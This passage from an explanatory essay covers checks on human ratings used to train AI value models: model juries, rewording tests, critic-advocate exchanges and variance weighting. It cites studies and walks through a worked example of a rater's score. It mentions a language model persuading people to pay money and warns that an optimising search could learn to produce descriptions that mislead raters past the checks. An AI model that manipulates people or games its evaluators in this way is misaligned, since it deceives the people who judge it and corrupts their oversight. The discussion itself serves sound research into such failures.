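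Extra models add little if they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every possible three-model jury from a pool of five models. The best of the ten juries was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the strongest models shared most of their errors. A second rater that learned from human approval may also share the human rater's errors and therefore confirm Marta's 8.

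Discussion between copies of a model can make their answers worse. Carro and colleagues gave some copies a true belief and others a false one, then had them discuss a debate in groups of three. A copy that was alone in being right gave up its answer 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for a copy that was alone in being wrong. This pattern reversed in groups of different models with different invented backgrounds, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models or the backgrounds caused the reversal.

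Models also have weaknesses that people lack. The solver's answers imitated the reader's own verdict, which would be unlikely to fool a human. In the test with the chatbot that asked for money without a cause, 32.4 per cent of people in the comparison group paid, whereas OpenAI had reported a success rate of up to 57 per cent when a language model replaced the human. The setups may differ in other ways, but a model is evidently not a safe stand-in for a person in such a test. It may be more useful for a narrower job, such as comparing a description with the list of facts and listing what is missing for a person to verify.

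### One query from start to finish

Suppose the developers apply the checks together to Marta's city, with invented scores. The rater reads Marta's version, gives it 8, and then answers a question about what happens to households that refuse to move. If the rater gets the answer wrong, the developers discard the 8, because she scored a different city from the one described.

If she gets it right, three writers who have seen only the facts describe the city again, and she scores their versions over the next two weeks, mixed in with other queries. Marta's version also comes up once more, which shows how much her answers vary when the text doesn't. Finally, she reads a short exchange between a critic and an advocate and gives a last score. The results might look like this:

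| | Three new wordings | Last score | What happens to the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 8, 7, 8 | 8 | the developers keep it |
| Case B | 5, 6, 5 | 5 | they replace it with 5.3 |
| Case C | 3, 8, 5 | torn between 3 and 8 | they record a range and give it less weight |

In case A, the answer stays at 8 with new wordings and a critic, which is good evidence that Marta's story didn't produce it. It could still be wrong if the list of facts leaves out something important. To check for this, the developers might also show the new wordings to a few fresh raters and ask what else they would want to know.

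In case B, the story seems to have added almost 3 points. The developers can keep Marta's text in the training data with the corrected score of 5.3, so that the value model learns that the canal and the excited child add no value. But they should not reward the search for finding texts that pass these checks, or the search will favor descriptions that mislead the rater in ways the checks miss.

Case C has the same average as case B. A standard statistical method would weight each average inversely to its variance. The variance of the three scores is 0.33 in case B and 6.33 in case C, so B would count 19 times as much, and C would hardly affect the value model. That would be reasonable if the spread came only from the wording, but this rater has heard both sides and is still torn. She likes that everyone gets a turn in the best flats and hates what the moves do to old neighbours. Recording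 a range from 3 to 8 shows that her values don't settle the question. If her scores had converged after the exchange, the spread would more likely have come from what each wording emphasised. Given the choice-blindness results, her own explanation of the spread would be weaker evidence than whether her scores converge.

The full procedure takes up time that a search is supposed to save the rater. A debate session in the study by Rahman and colleagues lasted about 11 minutes, so adding one to each of 500 queries would take more than 90 hours. Developers could reserve the full procedure for the scenarios with the highest predicted approval and a random sample of the rest.

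Discarding every verdict that changes would take less work, but it would remove many of the most useful ones. In the kidney study, people changed their answers most when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these answers are also the most informative about where a person draws the line. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six repeated pairs consistently, so the rule would have removed at least one pair for each of the other 47, usually a controversial one. A value model trained on the remaining answers would learn that people prefer the patient who gains twenty years to the one who gains five, but little in its training data would make it uncertain about harder choices.
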